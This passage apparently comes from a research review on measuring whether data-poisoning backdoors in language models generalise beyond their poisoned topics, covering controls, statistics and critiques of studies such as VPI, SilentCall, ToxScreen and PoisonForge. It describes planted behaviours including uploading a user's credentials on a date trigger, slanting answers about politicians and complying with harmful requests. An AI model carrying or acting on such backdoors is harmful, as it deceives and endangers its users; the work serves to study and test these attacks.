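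1. List the subtopics that people raise about Biden, such as health care, trade and space exploration. News coverage or real users' questions are a better source than the LLM that will write the prompts, which may overlook the same subjects both times. Without a list, the whole test could cover a handful of popular subjects and nobody would notice.
2. Assign subtopics at random to training, to testing or to both, and only then write the prompts. Closely related subtopics, such as insurance and drug prices, should stay together. On a subtopic that appears only in the test, the model can't succeed by repeating what the poison claimed about it.
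3. Take some test prompts from people who haven't seen the poison. If the backdoor works on their questions, the habits of one prompt generator can't be the reason. People also favour popular subjects, so these prompts need subtopic labels too.
4. Train a clean-topic control, keeping all other data and settings the same. It shows how often the model would be negative about Biden anyway, and rules out extra training on the topic as the cause.
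5. Test both models on contrast topics, such as other politicians. This exposes a model that has become negative about everyone.
6. Report near and far prompts separately, so that the mix of prompts doesn't determine the result.
7. Repeat the training with several random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Otherwise the result could come from one lucky or unlucky run.

What the tester splits by matters as much as when they split. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that makes a software agent upload the user's credentials when the system date is in 2026. They divided 9,455 synthetic conversations between training and testing before making a benign and a poisoned version of each, so no test conversation shares its opening with a training one. But the conversations cover only 200 themes, with an average of 47 conversations per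 theme, so nearly every theme probably appears in both sets. This overlap matters little when the trigger is a date, but with a topic trigger the tester would have to split by theme.

Contrast examples in training, unlike those in a test, can strengthen the backdoor itself, as the clean number lists did for the German backdoor. Clarke and colleagues saw the same effect in an image classifier whose trigger was a white patch. Adding correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training data raised the success rate on other digits from 9.8% to 60.5%. Two studies that use the same poison but different contrast examples in training may therefore measure different backdoors.

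### Fixing the number of poisoned samples and varying what they cover

The one explanation the seven steps don't rule out is that the far prompts may be harder to steer. For example, there may be less to criticise in Biden's space policy than in his health care policy, whatever the poisoned data contained. Random assignment evens this out on average, but with a dozen subtopics the groups can still differ a lot by chance.

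A stronger experiment gives every model the same number of poisoned samples and varies only the subtopics they cover. For example, a tester could divide 36 subtopics at random into groups A, B and C, and train three models on 120 poisoned samples each:

- Model 1 gets 10 samples on each of the 12 subtopics in A.
- Model 2 gets 10 samples on each of the 12 subtopics in B.
- Model 3 gets 5 samples on each of the 24 subtopics in A and B.

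The tester then tries all three models on new prompts from every group. The table gives invented success rates for two extreme cases, assuming the clean-topic controls are negative 10% of the time.

| Model | Rates on A, B and C if the models only repeat | Rates on A, B and C if they only steer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (poison covers A) | 60%, 10%, 10% | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| 2 (poison covers B) | 10%, 60%, 10% | 50%, 50%, 50% |
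| 3 (poison covers A and B) | 50%, 50%, 10% | 50%, 50%, 50% |

Prompts from A are near for model 1 and far for model 2, and the reverse is true for B. Comparing the two models on the same prompts therefore removes differences in difficulty. If $A_1$ is the success rate of model 1 on prompts from A, and so on,

$$\text{overlap effect}=\frac{(A_1-A_2)+(B_2-B_1)}{2}$$

This comes to 50 points in the repetition column and zero in the steering column. If one model is stronger on everything, its extra strength raises one bracket and lowers the other by the same amount, and so cancels out.

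Group C is far from the training topics of all three models. If model 3 had a higher rate on C than the other two, that would suggest that covering more subtopics helps a model learn a general attitude. Each model needs its own clean-topic control, since the training prompts differ. The poisoned answers should also be equally harsh in both groups, and the question templates should be the same.

No published study of a topic backdoor appears to have run this experiment. The closest results show that the choice of samples can matter even when their number is fixed. Lelle trained three classifiers, each with 22 poisoned samples and a different random seed. Their success rates had a standard deviation of about 22 points, which Lelle attributes to the samples each seed selected. The study doesn't show what distinguished the effective samples, and three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

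*Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023), a study of image classifiers, suggests that the diversity of the poisoned samples affects how well the attack works. It compares poisoned samples from a single class of images with poisoned samples from outside the training set. The two kinds differ in more than diversity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

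### Correcting for how easily prompts can be steered

A cheaper way to allow for difficulty is to take the clean-topic control and openly instruct it to be negative. Its success rate shows how much room the prompts leave for the behaviour. For each group of prompts,

$$\text{corrected effect}=\frac{\text{poisoned rate}-\text{control rate}}{\text{instructed rate}-\text{control rate}}$$

A value of 0 means the poison had no effect, and 1 means it worked as well as an explicit instruction. With the published rates for Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI), the correction gives 1.01 for Biden, 0.94 for OpenAI, 0.92 for abortion and 0.41 for code. The instructed rates in that study came from the teacher, a different model, so part of the shortfall on code could reflect a difference in ability between the two models.

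*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale to study inoculation prompting. It scores each unwanted trait relative to two reference models, the original and one with ordinary fine-tuning, and reports the raw scores in an appendix. Raw scores are worth reporting for backdoors too, because a corrected effect of 0.5 can mean 5 out of 10 possible successes or 50 out of 100.

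Some evidence suggests that prompts differ in how much room they leave for steering. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) poisoned models to insert a chosen word, such as "Guatemala", whenever they did a certain writing task. GPT-4o rated how much freedom each of four tasks gives the writer, from 1 to 10. Writing a poem from a title scored 7.0, and the other three scored between 3.0 and 3.9. The average success rate was 38.8% for poems and 12.3% to 17.1% for the two most constrained tasks. The rank correlation between freedom and success was 0.80, but with only four tasks, a sixth of all possible orderings would give a correlation at least that high.

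In the earlier 200-prompt example, the success rate was 60% on the 140 near prompts and 20% on the 60 far ones. Suppose the clean-topic control is negative on 10% of the prompts in each group. The poison's effect is then 50 percentage points on near prompts and 10 on far ones. If the instructed model is negative on 80% of the near prompts, the corrected near effect is (60 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 0.71. The corrected far effect depends on how often the instructed model is negative on the far prompts.

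| Instructed rate on far prompts | Corrected effect on far prompts |
|---|---|
| 80% | 10/70 = 0.14 |
| 50% | 10/40 = 0.25 |
| 30% | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| 15% | 10/5 = 2.00 |

In the first row, the far prompts are as steerable as the near ones, so difficulty doesn't explain why the backdoor is weaker on the far prompts. In the third row, difficulty explains much of the gap.

The correction becomes unstable when the instructed and control rates are close, as in the last row. There they differ by 5 points, or three prompts out of 60, and one fewer success for the instructed model would raise the result from 2.00 to 3.00. When this difference is so small compared with its margin of error, the tester should report only the raw rates. The instructed rate can also be low because the model refuses to criticise a politician on request, which is weak evidence about the prompts.

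Some prompts, like the factual questions in VPI, give a model no opportunity to show the behaviour. The tester can have someone identify these before running any models, and report results with and without them. Dropping every prompt on which the instructed model failed is riskier, because a single answer can fail by chance. Any estimate of the backdoor's success in use should still include the identified prompts, since real users ask factual questions.

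### Margins of error

Even without the correction, 60 far prompts can't settle whether the backdoor works on them. If all prompts are independent, the 95% margin for the difference between a poisoned rate $p_1$ and a control rate $p_0$, with $n$ prompts each, is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

For the far prompts, with rates of 20% and 10%, this gives a margin of about 13 points. The effect could be anywhere from −3 to 23 points, so the test can't rule out either no effect or a sizeable one. For the near prompts the margin is 9 or 10 points, so the effect of 50 points is clearly above zero. The gap between the two effects is 40 points, with a margin of 16, so the backdoor clearly works better on near prompts.

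The tester can often do better by comparing the models prompt by prompt, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Here the control is negative on 6 far prompts and the poisoned model on 12. If the 6 are all among the 12, the poison changed the result on 6 prompts and not on the other 54. The margin of error then falls to about 8 points, small enough for the interval to exclude zero. If the two models are negative on entirely different prompts, the margin rises to about 14 points.

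These formulas also tend to give margins that are too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which 95% intervals of this kind contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. It recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples. The difference is greatest when the rate is near zero. If a control is never negative on 60 prompts, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 6%.

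### Prompts that share a subtopic

Prompts on the same subtopic aren't independent. If the model has a complaint that fits one question about space exploration, it probably fits the next one too. Survey researchers measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in LLMs, gives as

$$1+\rho(m-1)$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts per subtopic, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on the same subtopic, which is 0 if sharing a subtopic makes no difference and 1 if all prompts on a subtopic succeed or fail together. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information.

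Suppose the 60 far prompts cover six subtopics with 10 prompts each, and the correlation is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7, so the 60 prompts give about as much information as 16 independent prompts. The margin for the far effect grows by a factor of √3.7, from 13 points to about 24. The table shows what the tester would gain from more prompts or more subtopics.

| Far prompts | Subtopics | Design effect | Equivalent independent prompts |
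|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 600 | 6 | 30.7 | 20 |
| 60 | 20 | 1.6 | 38 |
| 60 | 60 | 1.0 | 60 |

If a test has 60 prompts on six subtopics, writing ten times as many prompts on the same subtopics adds little information, while spreading the 60 over 20 subtopics more than doubles it. Running each prompt several times reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers, but five answers to each of 60 prompts are not 300 independent results.

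The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and the real value could be much lower or higher. When Miller grouped the questions in two reading tests by passage, the standard error tripled in one and rose by only 10% in the other. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can estimate a margin by repeatedly resampling whole groups, but this needs enough groups. A test with six far subtopics is well below the usual minimum, which *GYROval* puts at about 50 groups because standard errors that allow for grouping tend to be too small with fewer.

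### Variation between training runs

Testing on more prompts gives a more precise result for one trained model, but retraining with a different seed can change that result greatly. In one setting of *SilentCall*, Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same data with different seeds, and the backdoor succeeded on 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1% of triggered prompts. Each figure comes from 1,000 prompts, so the margin of error for the weakest model is about 3 points if the prompts are independent. The training loss, which measures how well a model fits its training data, was nearly the same in all four runs, so it could not be used to detect the difference.

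A few seeds aren't enough to estimate how often a backdoor takes hold. Pallakonda and colleagues note that if it takes hold in two of four runs, the 95% interval for the true share is roughly 7% to 93%. For this reason they don't report a probability for each setting.

To study overlap, a tester can calculate the difference between the near and far effects within each trained model, then check how much that difference varies across seeds. This partly removes differences in the backdoor's overall strength, though a run in which the backdoor barely works will show little gap. The controls also need several seeds. Dymkiewicz and colleagues train every version of their models three times, and their intervals allow for variation in both the training runs and the test answers.

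The choice of poisoned samples is another source of variation. Sun and colleagues repeated some experiments with three different draws of the training data. The median standard error was about 5 points, but for one model that had to insert "Michael Jackson", the success rate averaged 63.7% with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. If near and far results come from models trained on different poisoned samples, variation of this size could look like an effect of overlap.

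### Scoring the answers

Yes-or-no scoring can miss weak steering. Suppose sentiment runs from −5 to +5, a negative answer counts as a success, and the poison lowers the typical answer on far prompts from +3 to +1. If no answer becomes negative, the success rate stays at zero. An average score would detect the shift, but it can't show whether many answers became slightly less positive or a few became hostile. Reporting both the success rate and the average avoids these problems.

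The cut-off for a success matters too. For one of their general sentiment backdoors, Hughes and colleagues asked a judge whether each answer was "over-the-top negative, doom-and-gloom, or dramatically pessimistic". This criterion suits a backdoor trained on extreme answers but would probably exclude milder criticism, such as the VPI answer about gun violence that scored −2 and counted as a success.

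Judges also make mistakes, and a tester can correct for them if their error rates are known. Let $\theta$ be the true share of negative answers, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity (the share of negative answers it marks as negative) and $q_0$ its specificity (the share of other answers it marks as not negative). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the rate $p$ that the judge should report:

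$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the measured rate of 20% on far prompts corresponds to a true rate of 17.6%, and the control's measured rate of 10% corresponds to 5.9%. The poison's true effect on far prompts is then about 12 percentage points, compared with the measured 10.

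The steerability correction doesn't need this adjustment if the judge's error rates are the same for all models. Judge errors then shrink every difference between two rates by the same factor, $q_0+q_1-1$, which cancels when the tester divides one difference by another.

To estimate the judge's error rates, people have to label a sample of answers by hand. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to build this sample and calculate confidence intervals. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that when the judge is only slightly better than chance, the correction's denominator is close to zero, which makes the correction unstable. Too few labels can also make it unreliable. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a case in which specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of four corrected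 rates were negative.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to grouped data. It compares reviews of scientific papers, and calculates its margins of error by resampling whole papers and the judge's error rates together. A backdoor tester could do the same with subtopics in place of papers. The method assumes the judge is equally accurate on all items, which may not hold here, because a judge might mistake a factual answer about a war for criticism of the president. The tester should therefore have people label both near and far answers, without showing them the judge's verdict or which model wrote each answer.

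### PoisonForge

In *PoisonForge*, the trigger scenario is a task, such as writing a poem from a title. Sun and colleagues added 10 poisoned examples of the task to 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 other tasks. They tested the model on 500 new examples of the target task and on 10 examples from each of 50 tasks absent from training. With the most effective settings, 11 of 12 models inserted the chosen word in over 70% of the poems. On the 50 tasks absent from training, the average insertion rate across all models and settings was 0.47%.

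Those 50 tasks are a good test for off-target activation in general, but an average over all of them could hide activation on the few most similar to the target. The benchmark also splits the target task by example. Ten poem titles can't cover many subjects, so most test titles probably have little in common with the poisoned ones. But all the poems share one task instruction, which the main experiments don't reword, so those experiments can't show whether the backdoor responds to requests for poems in general or to that instruction.

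The main gap is that the target tasks lack a control. Sun and colleagues checked that the original models never produce the chosen words on the 50 other tasks, but they report no such rate for poems and stories. In some versions the chosen word is "birds", which is common in poems, and in others any year from 1970 to 2025 counts as a success, though a story may well mention one anyway. Training a clean-topic control on the same ten prompts with ordinary poems would show how much of the success rate comes from the poison.

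*PoisonForge* checks whether the content of the answers is new. In the version with years, the ten poisoned poems contained 7 different years, while the finished models used an average of 39. The models can't have copied the other years from the poison, although they might have written some of them without being poisoned. In the version with male pop singers, the models mostly used the two or three names from the poison. About half of the distinct names they produced were new, but these came up only occasionally. Counting distinct names therefore makes the answers look more original than they are, and the share of all mentions that are new would be more informative.

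### ToxScreen

The controls in *ToxScreen* are stronger for its fixed triggers than for its Elon Musk backdoor. In one set of models, the word "pls" makes the model comply with harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues trained the matching controls on the same requests, but without the trigger and with refusals as the responses. The controls' training data therefore covers the same subject matter as the poisoned data, much like that of a clean-topic control.

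They also tested these backdoors on six sets of 100 requests, ranging from the dataset that supplied the poison to three that played no part in training. This gives a rough scale of distance from the poisoned data, but they don't measure how much the sets overlap, and collections of harmful requests tend to cover the same kinds of harm. Repetition is less of a concern here because the judge checks whether the answer does what the request asked for, so a memorised answer to a different request would usually fail.

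The Musk backdoor has no such safeguard, because the same complaint can count as a success on many prompts. Hughes and colleagues defined its target with a list of biographical facts. If Claude used this list to write the 592 poisoned samples and the 60 test prompts, the same facts probably appear in both.

The main results compare each backdoored model's answers to prompts about Musk with its answers to other prompts. They omit the control's rate on the 60 Musk prompts, so they don't show how often an unpoisoned model would criticise him. Prompts in one of the eight categories, "adversarial", may invite criticism from any model. Even a control rate would be hard to interpret, because the controls' training data contained no prompts about Musk.

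The test for off-target activation is also too narrow, because it uses 100 prompts that don't mention Musk and the judge counts only negativity towards him. A model that had become hostile to every public figure could therefore still score close to zero. Poisoning appears to have changed the *ToxScreen* models in other ways. In a post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that models with refusal or sentiment backdoors were between 7.5 points less accurate and 10 points more accurate than the controls on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

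The scoring rule also leaves out answers that don't discuss Musk. If 40 of 60 answers discuss him and 30 of those are negative, the reported rate is 75%, although only half of the prompts produced the planted behaviour. The rate is a reasonable measure of how the model talks about Musk, but it can overstate the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor works. It is also uncertain because there are so few prompts. If all 60 answers discuss Musk, the lowest of the six models' rates, 55%, has a 95% interval of about 43% to 67%, even before allowing for shared subtopics.

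Hughes and colleagues have released the models, so other researchers could fill some of these gaps without new training. They could ask the models about other technology executives and use a judge to score negativity towards each one. They could also try questions about Musk written by people who hadn't seen the poisoned training data. A clean-topic control would take one more training run per model, with ordinary answers to the 592 Musk prompts.

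## What poisoning studies found on prompts unlike the poison

No published study appears to have varied how much poisoned samples and test prompts overlap in topic while keeping the rest of an LLM backdoor fixed. The nearest experiments change which samples make up the poison, or test on data from a different source. In these, success rates don't reliably fall as test prompts become less like the poison. Some backdoors worked nearly every time on an unfamiliar task, though one almost never worked on new texts about its own topic.

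### Same number of poisoned samples, different content

In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, trigger, ordinary training data and number of poisoned samples the same, and changed only which poisoned samples they used. Across three backdoors in a Llama 3 model, success rates on held-out prompts ranged from 3% to 80%.

In one test, the model learns to refuse any request that contains a certain date phrase. The training data has 200 ordinary examples and four poisoned ones.

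| The four poisoned samples | Success rate on new requests |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random (average) | 4% |
| Four copies of the sample that worked best alone | 0% |
| The four samples that worked best alone | 49% |
| The best set found by adding one sample at a time | 76% |

The claim here is that a backdoor with a fixed trigger works on new subject matter. The failure of the four copies fits the idea that the poison must be varied for a backdoor to spread to new subjects. But even the best pair of different samples scored 0%, so one sample may have been too few regardless of its topic. The set that reached 76% covered astronomy, literature, linguistics and current events, but Muhamed and colleagues note that diversity doesn't explain all the differences between sets.

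A set of samples might also succeed because it resembles the test prompts. In one comparison, the researchers also took into account how similar each sample's internal activations were to those of validation prompts. Success rose from 37% to 42% for the refusal backdoor and from 0% to 31% for another, but fell from 57% to 47% for the third, so closeness by this measure didn't help consistently. Because the measure mixes subject, wording and format, it can't isolate the effect of topic overlap.

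Wu and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of wording. In one of their attacks on multiple-choice exam questions, the trigger is a change in the option labels from "A." to "(A)", and the planted behaviour is to pick the first option. With 1% of the data poisoned, a model trained on 50 different poisoned questions, each repeated four times, picked the first option on 56.2% of held-out questions with the trigger. When they replaced the repeats with four paraphrases of each question, the rate rose above 92%.

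Both versions have 200 poisoned samples about the same 50 questions, so new subject matter can't explain the increase. The more varied wording probably explains it, although the researchers also paraphrased the ordinary questions and trained only one model per version. The model can't have succeeded by recalling an answer either, because the first option is different in each new question. This is good evidence that varying the poison's wording can matter even when its subject matter stays the same, but it doesn't show what would happen if the subject matter changed.

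### New numbers in the same problems

*Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* uses the test prompts closest to the poison, which are the poisoned maths problems with new numbers. The poison trains a model to switch to a different problem partway through its reasoning. For example, when asked for the last three digits of 59 factorial, the model may start correctly and then begin multiplying Fibonacci numbers. The problem itself is the trigger, with no added phrase.

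The researchers linked four such problems in a chain, so the poison trained the model to make three switches. The table averages their success rates.

| Poisoned samples per problem | Numbers in the poison | New numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.0% | 11.7% |
| 30 | 35.6% | 25.3% |
| 40 | 82.5% | 32.7% |
| 50 | 68.7% | 70.0% |
| 60 | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| 70 | 74.3% | 76.3% |

The researchers describe the rates on seen and unseen numbers as similar, which is true of most rows, but with 40 samples the model switched 50 percentage points more often on numbers it had trained on. The sampling error for that difference is about 9 points, so chance in the choice of test prompts can't explain it.

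The gap also depended on a short meaningless string, which in the main version of the poison comes just before the model switches problems. A model trained on 40 samples without the string had almost no gap, at 35.0% for seen numbers and 32.7% for new ones. With the string in the answer as well, the gap was 43 points. The string may have helped the model memorise particular problems, but the gap disappears with 70 samples, and there seems to be only one trained model per setting. Testing only on the poisoned prompts would still have badly overstated how well the 40-sample backdoor worked on new numbers.

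This is a weak test of the claim about new prompts on the same topic, because the set of phrasings and the poisoned reasoning also stay the same. A model that had memorised the rule "when you see a factorial, switch to Fibonacci" would pass it.

Some models combined two switches to go from the first problem to the third, which no poisoned sample does. This is hard to explain as the repetition of any single poisoned sample, but it was rare, happening on at most 9% of the prompts with new numbers. The switches also often had no effect on what the user would see. With 70 samples per problem, the model gave a poisoned final answer to only 14% of the prompts with new numbers.

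### New texts on the same topic

Wu and colleagues poisoned a classifier to label any tweet about AI as negative, then tested it on 300 held-out texts about AI that weren't negative. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the results were close to perfect, but at lower rates they depended on where the poison came from.

The model trained on a separate dataset in some versions and on a poisoned benchmark in others. The benchmark was a test set of only 2,500 texts, which the researchers repeated or paraphrased to reach 10,000 training examples. The counts of original texts below are derived from that description.

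| Source of the training data | Poisoned samples | Original AI texts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dataset, 1% poisoned | 100 | 100 | At least 99% |
| Benchmark, 2% poisoned | 200 | 50 | Under 8% |
| Benchmark, 10% poisoned | 1,000 | 250 | 100% |

The model with twice as many poisoned samples, but half as many original texts, hardly ever showed the behaviour. Wu and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's poisoned texts may cover a narrower range of AI content, which could limit generalisation. They didn't test this, and they ran each configuration only once.

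Their suggestion is plausible. Paraphrasing raised the success rate for exam questions, where the trigger was a format, but the tweet classifier's rate stayed under 8% even with paraphrasing. If the classifier had to learn that the texts had "AI" in common, it may have needed texts about more kinds of AI rather than paraphrases of the same 50, which change only the wording.

The origin of the test texts could produce the same result. Wu and colleagues took the benchmark's AI texts from an independent pool generated by a language model. They say the 300 test texts were held out, but not which pool they came from. If the test texts came from the same pool as the separate dataset's poison, they would probably be closer to that poison in subject and style. The 99% success rate would then partly reflect this overlap, and the rate of under 8% would be the better estimate for unfamiliar texts.

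The ordinary training examples differed too. The separate dataset had about 9,900 distinct ordinary tweets, while the benchmark had about 2,450, which the model saw repeatedly or in paraphrase. To test coverage alone, researchers could repeat 25 AI texts from the separate dataset four times each, matching the 100 poisoned samples in the successful version, and keep the ordinary tweets unchanged. This simple form of the fixed-count experiment described earlier would need only a few training runs of a small model.

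Wu and colleagues also removed training paraphrases whose ROUGE-L similarity to any text in the released benchmark was at least 0.7. This filter limits the effect of overlap on the benchmark score, but it doesn't check for overlap with the separate set of 300 texts used to measure the attack success rate.

Another of their backdoors makes a model refuse harmless requests about preventing self-harm or reducing the harm from drug use. They generated the 300 test requests independently, and the model refused 82% to 100% of them. The topics are narrow, so many test requests probably share a subtopic with the poison. Because the same refusal fits every request, we can't tell from the answers whether the model has learned a rule about the topic or is reacting to familiar requests.

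Wu and colleagues found a large gap between training and test results when they used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The poisoned pairs marked an answer critical of AI as the better one. After training, two models gave the critical answer the higher probability in 98.7% and 99.6% of those pairs, but on held-out prompts they wrote critical answers only 30% and 7% of the time, up from 1% before training.

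The two measures aren't comparable, so this result doesn't show that the models memorised the poison without generalising. Ranking two finished answers is easier than writing one, and a model can rank a critical answer above its alternative while giving some other answer a higher probability than either. Wu and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Asking the models to write answers to the poisoned training prompts would show how much of the gap comes from new prompts and how much from the change from ranking to writing.

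### A familiar trigger in unfamiliar tasks

When a backdoor's trigger doesn't depend on the prompt's topic, a tester can put it in a very different kind of text. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, tests a fixed trigger phrase in five software repositories that were not in the poisoned training data. In each repository, the agent gets the same harmless task with and without the phrase. With 20 runs per condition, the margin of error for a single repository can exceed 20 percentage points.

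Comparing results with and without the trigger is essential on unfamiliar data. Hughes and colleagues report that their backdoors, which stop models refusing requests, still work on the three sets of requests not used in training. On their main test set, a 12-billion-parameter model with the strongest such backdoor complied with 79% of requests with the trigger and 45% without it, so the trigger accounts for only 34 points.

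Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest example in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*. Their trigger is a style of writing, such as that of the Bible or a legal document, and it makes the poisoned model add a sentence directing the reader to a website. They poisoned models using Alpaca's general instructions, then tested them on 200 customer support tickets, a task they treat as unknown to the attacker during poisoning.

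In all four models, the backdoor activated on at least 97% of tickets written in the Bible style and on at most 2.5% of tickets without it. The high success rates for some other triggers are much less informative. In the table, "rewritten by ChatGPT" means that an OpenAI model reworded the text without aiming for a particular style. The gain is the success rate minus the false positive rate.

| Trigger and model | Alpaca: success | Alpaca: false positives | Tickets: success | Tickets: false positives | Gain on tickets |
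|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible style, Llama 3.1 | 96.0% | 1.0% | 100.0% | 2.5% | 97.5 points |
| Fixed sentence, Llama 3.1 | 100.0% | 19.5% | 99.5% | 36.5% | 63.0 points |
| Legal style, Llama 3.1 | 63.0% | 13.0% | 90.0% | 73.5% | 16.5 points |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT, DeepSeek-14B | 60.5% | 11.5% | 98.5% | 97.5% | 1.0 point |

The legal style had a higher success rate on tickets than on instructions like those in the poison, but the model added the sentence to most tickets, whatever their style. The backdoor had spread to the new task but largely no longer depended on the trigger. Support tickets are already fairly formal, so the model may have treated ordinary tickets as legal prose. It may also have learned to leave the sentence out when a prompt had some feature of Alpaca's ordinary instructions, which the tickets lacked.

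The Bible result is good evidence that a backdoor can carry over to new subject matter, but it doesn't show that the backdoored model has learned a general idea of biblical style. Wei and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with the same kind of instruction to rewrite both the poisoned samples and the test texts, so the two probably share some words, such as "shall", and the rewriting model's own habits. Testing with biblical prose written by people or a different model would separate the style from these habits. The repeated answer isn't a concern here, since the attacker wants the same sentence every time.

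Longer training may make a backdoor depend more on its original task. *BadLingual* (2025) studies backdoors triggered by a language, such as German. Models trained for too many steps transferred poorly to other tasks, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to incidental features of the training data. They estimate that overfitting may begin before 500 steps for French, but only after 2,000 for German and Italian. A single test after training could therefore give different results for the same poison depending on when training stopped.

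### When the training data has nothing to repeat

Two lines of work more convincingly rule out that the model is just repeating poisoned content, because the relevant content never appears in the fine-tuning data. However, neither tests a topic backdoor like VPI.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

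A control copy, trained on lists that the same model wrote without the instruction about owls, showed no comparable increase. The preference also didn't carry over when the researchers put the lists in a model's prompt instead of training it on them, which suggests that the numbers held no message a reader could decode. Neither word overlap nor subtopic labels would connect these lists with a question about animals.

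This is strong evidence that training can pass on a preference without any shared subject matter. But the preference has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor. The effect also generally requires the model that generates the data and the model trained on it to start from the same base model, so it is unlikely to explain VPI's results, where Llama was trained on poisoned answers from an OpenAI model.

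A preference can transfer from numbers to animals, but the transfer appears fragile and still seems to depend on wording. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traces the effect to a small number of tokens where models with different preferences would have continued the text differently. Excluding those tokens from training removed most of the effect, and small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually did too.

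The other line of work concerns new triggers. Saxena also tried a trigger instruction about ducks, and reworded versions of it again activated the misaligned behaviour. These versions were still about ducks, so a shared word could explain part of this result too.

A shared word is much less likely to explain the "inductive backdoors" in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to answer as various US presidents when the prompt contained an eight-digit code. Part of each code gave the president's place in the sequence of presidents, and the other digits were random. They left Barack Obama and Donald Trump out of the training data, then tested the model with their codes. In some training runs, the model answered as the right president.

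The fine-tuning data contained neither these codes nor answers in the style of Obama or Trump, so the model had no poisoned answer to copy. The digits in the new codes also occur in the old ones, but none of the old codes leads to Trump. The model must have inferred the rule and applied it to a new case. It did so only with some random seeds and did no better than chance with the others.

In another experiment, a model was fine-tuned on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the year in which the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in that film. The fine-tuning data taught the opposite behaviour, so the model can't have been repeating that data.

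In both experiments, the model had already learned a great deal about the characters in pre-training, so fine-tuning only had to teach it which one to play. A model poisoned to respond negatively to a politician may likewise draw on criticism from its pre-training when the poison contains none.
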